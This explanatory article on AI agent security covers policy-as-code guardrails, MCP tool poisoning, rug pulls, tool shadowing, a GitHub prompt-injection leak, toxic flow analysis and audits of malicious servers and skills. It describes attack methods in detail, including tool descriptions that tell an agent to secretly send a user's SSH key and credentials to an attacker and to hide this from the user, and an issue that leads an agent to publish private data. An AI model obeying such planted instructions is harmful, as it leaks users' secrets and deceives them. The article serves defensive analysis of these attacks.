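A rule can also be wrong even when every condition is simple. The Guardrails release post gives a rule that is meant to stop an agent from emailing outsiders after it has read the user's inbox. The rule uses the pattern `.*@[^ourcompany.com$].*` to recognise outside addresses. In this notation, square brackets that begin with ^ match any single character except those listed. The pattern therefore checks only whether the first character after the @ is missing from the list, rather than comparing the address with ourcompany.com.

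The list contains the letters a, c, m, n, o, p, r, u and y, plus the full stop and the dollar sign. The rule catches bob@gmail.com because g is not on the list. It misses eve@attacker.com because a is on the list, and it misses every address at outlook.com and yahoo.com because o and y are too. Invariant Labs does not mention the problem, but anyone who knows the notation can confirm it from the printed rule. Invariant Labs says in the post that the rule stops leaks of personal data, but none of the rule's conditions checks for personal data.

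Another example in the same post does the check correctly by matching every address that does not end in @ourcompany.com. Even that version can miss an attacker's address if the email tool accepts several addresses in one field and a colleague's comes last.

Two rules in the 2024 paper also look reversed. One should forbid emails after the agent has read personal data unless the recipient owns the document, but as printed it applies when the recipient is the owner. The other should block a risky kind of code after a visit to an unsafe website, but its pattern matches trusted.com. These are probably slips in illustrations, and there is no sign that they harmed anyone. The email pattern matters more because Invariant Labs' *Invariant Guardrails*, the page from which developers install the software, uses it as the main example, and developers often copy such examples.

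If specialists in agent security can publish a rule like this, ordinary developers will make similar mistakes. The mistake is easy to miss because the rule would appear to work in a quick test with a Gmail address. But a reader can find the mistake, explain it and fix it in one line, which nobody can do with a model's tendency to trust the wrong email.

Software can help with some errors. *VEPA* (2026) checks new rules for conflicts, where two rules give opposite answers for the same event, and for regressions, where a rule added to fix one failure overturns decisions that were right before. The rules in Fischer's language only forbid things, so they can't conflict in this way, but each new one can block something useful. *Tether* (2026) embeds its policy language in Lean 4, a system for writing machine-checked proofs. But proving that an engine enforces its policy correctly would not have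 caught the faulty email pattern, because the error was in the policy itself.

### Who writes the rules?

For an agent with a narrow job, people can write many of the rules themselves. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) examined such agents in three benchmarks and found that simple fixed checks could enforce many of their requirements with little overhead. Validating a tool's arguments or always asking the user to confirm was often enough. Even the requirements that depended on earlier steps were simple, such as blocking every other tool until the user has logged in.

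Rules can make a narrow agent more useful. Palumbo and colleagues translated the written policies of a simulated airline into formal rules and gave the agent an explanation whenever a rule blocked an action. The average success rate across three models rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, although one model did slightly worse. In a simulated shop, the average rose from 86.3% to 87.4%.

Writing rules by hand becomes slow when the policy is long. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used a language model to translate a policy into Cedar, a formal language for access rules. The policy had 88 rules for an agent that handles medical records, 23 of which another team had already coded by hand. A conventional program checked the translation for syntax errors and contradictions, and a second model judged whether it matched the original text.

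The generated rules covered more of the policy than the 23 handwritten ones, but they also blocked between 94% and 100% of the ordinary runs in which the agent tried to change a record. Mondl and colleagues present this as evidence of wider coverage, but a hospital could not use an agent that can almost never save anything. The test replayed old recordings, so the agents could not respond to a refusal, for instance by asking for the confirmation that one rule required. The researchers did not measure how many tasks an agent could still complete. Cedar also doesn't track earlier actions on its own, so it is poorly suited to rules about the order of actions, which Fischer's language was designed for.

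General-purpose agents raise a different problem, because whether they need a tool depends on the request. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a tool that sends money. The agent needs it when the user asks it to refund whoever paid him last week, but should never use it when he asks for a summary of his inbox. A fixed rule must either allow the tool and risk theft or forbid it and prevent the refund.

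Sapien, which was developed mainly at Google, has a language model write a new policy for each task. The model normally receives only the user's request and the tool descriptions, so an attacker's email can't influence it. For the refund, the policy can require the agent to list recent transactions first. It can then allow a payment only to someone on that list, for the amount that person sent. Ordinary software enforces the policy, and a simple check takes less than a millisecond.

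The researchers assumed that an attacker had complete control of the agent and checked whether the policy would still allow any sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, Sapien's policies ruled out 93% to 95% of attacks, depending on the model. On Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks and more than 600 tools, they ruled out 64.6% of 212 attacks with Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared with 32.4% for a simple list of permitted tools. The policies reduced usefulness only slightly, with agents completing one to five fewer of the 97 AgentDojo tasks. Time was a larger drawback, because writing a policy took 43 to 100 seconds per AgentDojo task.

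This answers the objection that fixed rules can't suit a general-purpose agent, but it makes the defence depend on a model's judgement again. If the model misunderstands the request, the software enforces the wrong policy. In one case, a policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel" when the database said "London Luxury", and blocked a legitimate action. In others, a policy specified the right code repository but not the file, so an attacker could have changed other files there. This is still safer than relying on the agent, because the model usually writes the policy before any untrusted text arrives. The exception is a request such as "do the tasks on this web page", where the page determines part of the policy.

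More than four fifths of the attacks that Sapien failed to rule out depended on meaning. A policy can require that an email go only to Alice, but Tiffany and colleagues found no fixed check that could verify that the email's summary was accurate. They use a second model to judge such cases, and in their security test they assumed an attacker could fool it every time.

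## What does he think is dangerous about the growth of MCP?

MCP makes it easy to connect an agent to tools written by strangers. In 2025 Fischer and his colleagues warned of two dangers. A tool's author can attack the agent through the tool's description, and an agent can leak private data by using legitimate tools together. Researchers have since surveyed public MCP servers and found very few malicious descriptions but many ordinary security flaws. The risk from combining legitimate tools is harder to avoid because most useful agents have it.

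### Instructions hidden in a tool's description

The model reads a tool's full description to decide when and how to call the tool, but the user often sees only the name or a short summary. Tool poisoning, which Beurer-Kellner and Fischer named in Invariant Labs' April 2025 notification, relies on this difference.

They tried it on Cursor with a tool that seemed to add two numbers. The tool also took a free-text "side note". Its description instructed the model to read two files on the user's computer and copy them into the side note, claiming that the tool would not work otherwise. One file held Cursor's MCP settings, which often include credentials for other services. The other was a private SSH key, which can let anyone who has it log in to other machines. The model was also instructed not to mention the files and to distract the user by explaining addition. Cursor's agent followed these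 instructions, and the server received both files along with the numbers.

Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog showed only a simplified summary. Even the expanded view left out part of the input, so the key never appeared on screen and the user thought he was approving an addition. A fuller dialog would help, though an attacker could tell the model to encode the key first so it looked like meaningless text.

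Even if a user reads the whole description before approving a tool, the server's owner can change the description afterward, in an attack called a rug pull. Beurer-Kellner and Fischer compare this to attacks on package indexes, where someone publishes a harmless package and later adds harmful code.

In tool shadowing, the description of one tool changes how the agent uses another. In their second demonstration, they connected Cursor to a trusted server that could send email and to a malicious server with another adding tool. The adding tool's description claimed that, for technical reasons, every email had to go to a certain address, which was the attacker's. The agent sent all emails there, even when the user had named a different recipient, and the change was visible only in the arguments of the tool call. The agent never needed to run the adding tool, because its description was already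 in the model's context. If the attacker added the instruction later through a rug pull, the visible log would contain only trusted tools.

These were demonstrations on one client, without success rates. MCPTox, a benchmark released in August 2025, tested the attack more widely. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark's designers ran 1,312 malicious cases against 20 models, using tools from 45 real servers. The attack worked most often on OpenAI's o1-mini, at 72.8%, and every model refused fewer than 3% of the cases. All of those models are now old.

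Beurer-Kellner and Fischer proposed three fixes:

- Clients should show users the full descriptions and mark the parts meant for the model.
- Clients should pin the version of each server and its tools. Before using a tool, the client would compare a hash of its description (a short code that changes if the text does) with the one the user approved.
- Developers should put stricter boundaries between servers and control the data that flows from one to another.

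Pinning would stop a changed description, but not one that was malicious from the start. The third fix is harder than it sounds because, in the email demonstration, the malicious server's description alone misled the model, and no data had to pass through the server. A boundary would therefore have to cover descriptions too, or a rule would have to check each recipient against the user's request.

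### Leaks through trusted tools

In May 2025 Milanta and Beurer-Kellner showed that an agent can leak data even when none of its tools is malicious. Invariant Labs set up a GitHub account with several private repositories (a repository is a project's store of files) and a public one for a Pac-Man game. Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. In an issue, the attacker praised the game and asked for the project's introduction to say more about its author, including a list of his other repositories. The attacker added that the author did not care about privacy.

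The user then asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. The agent read the private repositories and proposed a change to the public one, where anybody could see it. The change included the name of a private project, the user's plan to move to South America and his salary.

GitHub's MCP server worked as designed. Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each tool call by default, but Milanta and Beurer-Kellner point out that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* describes this as somewhat reckless, though probably realistic. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* is more forgiving, since checking every detail of every call soon becomes a burden.

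The open-source developer Simon Willison called the case an example of the "lethal trifecta", in which an agent can see private data, read content that an attacker may have written and send data out. Willison had worried that users would create this combination by connecting several servers, but GitHub's server included all three on its own. He did not know what the best fix was.

Milanta and Beurer-Kellner proposed a rule for Guardrails that lets an agent use only one repository per session. Under this rule, the agent could not have opened a private repository after reading the public issues. The rule would also block legitimate work across two projects, such as copying a bug fix from one to the other. Because it compares the repository names in pairs of calls, it would probably miss a search across the whole account, which doesn't specify a repository but could still reveal the names of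 private projects.

They also wrote that GitHub alone could not solve the problem by patching its server. But arguably the user gave the agent too much access. With an access token valid only for the Pac-Man repository, the agent could not have read anything private, whatever the issue contained. DevClass lists narrow tokens as a remedy alongside the one-repository rule. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner also want agents to have access only to the repositories they need, but they consider tokens too rigid.

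For an agent that only sorts public issues, the narrow token is the better choice. GitHub enforces it, the user needs no extra software, and it would also limit a search across the account. The rule is more convenient for a developer who switches between public and private projects all day. Without it, he would have to keep switching between narrow tokens or use a single token for everything, which would bring the danger back. Some data can't be divided this way. An email inbox, for example, contains both private messages and text from strangers. So narrow tokens would have prevented this leak, but they don't solve the general problem.

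As a partial fix, GitHub's hosted MCP server now scans tool calls that involve public repositories and by default blocks any that contain an exposed secret, such as an access key. GitHub warns that this won't stop leaks of other data and advises users to limit their tokens' permissions. The demonstration leaked a salary, which the scan isn't designed to catch, so it might well still work. DevClass also reports a proposal to show agents only text from people who already have permission to change the repository, but this would keep agents from seeing many useful bug reports written by outsiders.

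### Looking for dangerous combinations

Invariant Labs (2025) turned the GitHub case into a general method, toxic flow analysis, in a July post that Fischer co-signed. The analysis starts with a graph of the sequences in which an agent could use its tools. It labels each tool by how far its output can be trusted, how sensitive its data is and whether it can send data out. It then looks for paths through the graph that would lead to a security violation, and scores them. For the GitHub agent, the labels might look like this:

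| Tool | Untrusted text | Private data | Can send data out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read public issues | Yes | No | No |
| Read private files | No | Yes | No |
| Propose a public change | No | No | Yes |

Each tool seems reasonable on its own, but using them from top to bottom produces the leak.

Each added tool doubles the number of tool combinations to consider. Ten tools have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets, and 30 have 2³⁰, which is over a billion. Order also matters, and ten tools can form nearly ten million sequences even if the agent uses each tool at most once. The graph is much smaller, since ten tools have at most 90 links from one tool to a different one.

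However, most agents can call any tool after any other, so the graph contains nearly every possible link. Finding a dangerous path then mostly means checking whether the agent has all three parts of the trifecta. Records of what agents actually do can make the method more selective, and Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) describes the method as combining such records with an agent's configuration.

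Invariant Labs released a preview of the analysis in MCP-scan, a program that examines the servers and tools connected to applications such as Cursor on a user's computer. A warning means that a dangerous sequence is possible, not that the agent will carry it out or that its model would obey an injection. A clean result doesn't prove that the agent is safe, because some labels may be wrong and a server's owner can change a tool after the scan. A general tool such as a command line can read, fetch and send almost anything, so labels do little to narrow down the risk. The post gives no formula for the scores and no error rates.

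The consultancy Thoughtworks offers an outside view. In the April 2026 edition of Thoughtworks' *Technology Radar* (2026), toxic flow analysis is rated "Assess", which means worth exploring and ranks below "Adopt" and "Trial". It had the same rating in Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025), where the company described it as "still in its early stages". By April the description was warmer than the rating, and Thoughtworks strongly encouraged teams that work with agents to use the method. (Thoughtworks published a newer edition in November 2026.)

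Thoughtworks was more cautious about Agent Scan, Snyk's scanner for MCP servers and agent skills. The scanner shares information about the user's components with Snyk, and Thoughtworks advises teams to check the scanner's false alarms before making it compulsory. Thoughtworks also says that most useful agents now have the lethal trifecta by default. If so, a scanner that warns about every trifecta will warn about most useful agents, and its value will depend on how well it ranks the risks.

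### Have clients and the protocol improved?

Some clients now show more, but the improvement is uneven. Huang and colleagues tested seven clients against four kinds of tool poisoning, using the same model in all but one. Five did not check tool descriptions for suspicious content before passing them to the model. Claude Desktop and Cline displayed every argument of a call, but users had to scroll sideways to see long ones. The researchers put stolen credentials just out of view, in a "side note" like the one in the 2025 demonstration.

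According to Huang and colleagues, the MCP specification does not require clients to check descriptions. Its login rules are also loose. It treats OAuth, a common standard for granting access, as optional, and heise online criticised the protocol's authentication guidance at the time of the GitHub case. In July 2026, Padilla's *Exposed by Design* tested 414 servers on the public internet and found that 91.8% did not use OAuth. A server that only offers public information may not need a login, but Padilla also found 687 tools that could run system commands with no access controls, and 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report.

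The official registry of MCP servers does not include pinning either. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected all 21,643 servers in the registry in August 2026 and found that it does not record tool definitions. A client therefore can't use the registry to check whether a tool's description has changed, but it can keep its own copy or hash.

Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 40.6% had at some point changed their registry description or destination while keeping the same identifiers. In 370 cases the server moved to a different host, and MCP has no mechanism for notifying users who have already installed the server. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a hostile takeover, so the conditions for a rug pull are common.

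### Attacks outside the laboratory

The clearest example of a real attack is postmark-mcp, a copy of a legitimate email tool. Its first fifteen releases were clean, according to the security news site The Hacker News (2026), but the next one added a line of code that sent the attacker a blind copy of every email. Koi Security, which found it in September 2025, called it the first malicious MCP server in the real world.

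This resembles a rug pull, but the attacker changed the tool's code rather than instructions for the model. Pinning an earlier release would have protected users. Showing users the tool's description would not have helped, and neither would rules on the agent's tool calls. The agent asked the server to send an ordinary email, and the server added the extra recipient afterwards, where Guardrails could not detect it. Defending against this kind of attack means checking the server's code or limiting what the server can do.

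Microsoft (2026) credits Invariant Labs with first disclosing tool poisoning and says that such techniques were observed in 2026 against a growing range of company agents. It names no victims and gives no numbers, and the attack it describes in detail is a scenario in which a changed tool description makes a finance agent send out thirty unpaid invoices. Microsoft also sells the controls it recommends, so its account is weak evidence of how often these attacks occur.

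Surveys of public servers suggest that obvious tool poisoning is rare. Kraishan scanned the code of 14,353 servers for known signs of it, such as instructions to hide something from the user, and found none, though the scan would have missed disguised instructions. Li and Gao analysed 67,057 servers from six registries in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) and found 18 with suspicious descriptions, or about 0.03%. Huang and colleagues cite a much higher figure from an earlier study, 5.5% of 1,899 servers. Kraishan warns that such differences may be due as much to the detectors used as to the servers themselves.

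Ordinary flaws are much easier to find. After correcting for false alarms, Kraishan estimates that about 7.6% of the scanned servers have a serious weakness, usually because they accept network connections without proper authentication. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) confirmed 24 MCP vulnerabilities in the public catalogue of software flaws, though that catalogue would not normally include a server that is malicious by design. Most of the 24 let an attacker run commands or reach files that should be off limits, as flaws in older kinds of software do. Beurer-Kellner and Fischer were right that tool poisoning works, but a company choosing an MCP server today is more likely to get a carelessly programmed one than one with a poisoned description.

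### Snyk's audit of agent skills

Attackers have been more active in agent skills. Snyk's ToxicSkills audit, published in February 2026, covered 3,984 skills from two public collections, ClawHub and skills.sh. It found at least one critical issue in 534 of them, or 13.4%. Human reviewers confirmed that 76 skills, about 1.9%, were malicious. All 76 contained harmful code, and 91% also used prompt injection, which can get an agent to run code it would otherwise reject.

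The smaller number is more reliable, because "critical" includes suspicious downloads, which Snyk defines to include files from unfamiliar GitHub users that may be harmless. The headline is even less reliable. The scanner flagged prompt injection in only 2.6% of ClawHub's skills, not the 36% in the headline, and the 1,467 "malicious payloads" are skills with any security flaw, including access keys left in by accident.

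Snyk sells security scanning and used the audit to promote its scanner. It reports that the scanner's critical-level checks caught 90% to 100% of the confirmed malicious skills and raised no false alarms on 100 popular ones. That is an easy test, because the scanner was bound to recognise most of the malicious skills if it had helped to find them, and popular skills are probably cleaner than the rest.

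Still, 76 confirmed cases are far more than anyone has documented among MCP servers. Snyk traced more than 40 skills, all with an identical pattern, to a single account. An author needed only a text file and a week-old GitHub account to publish on ClawHub.
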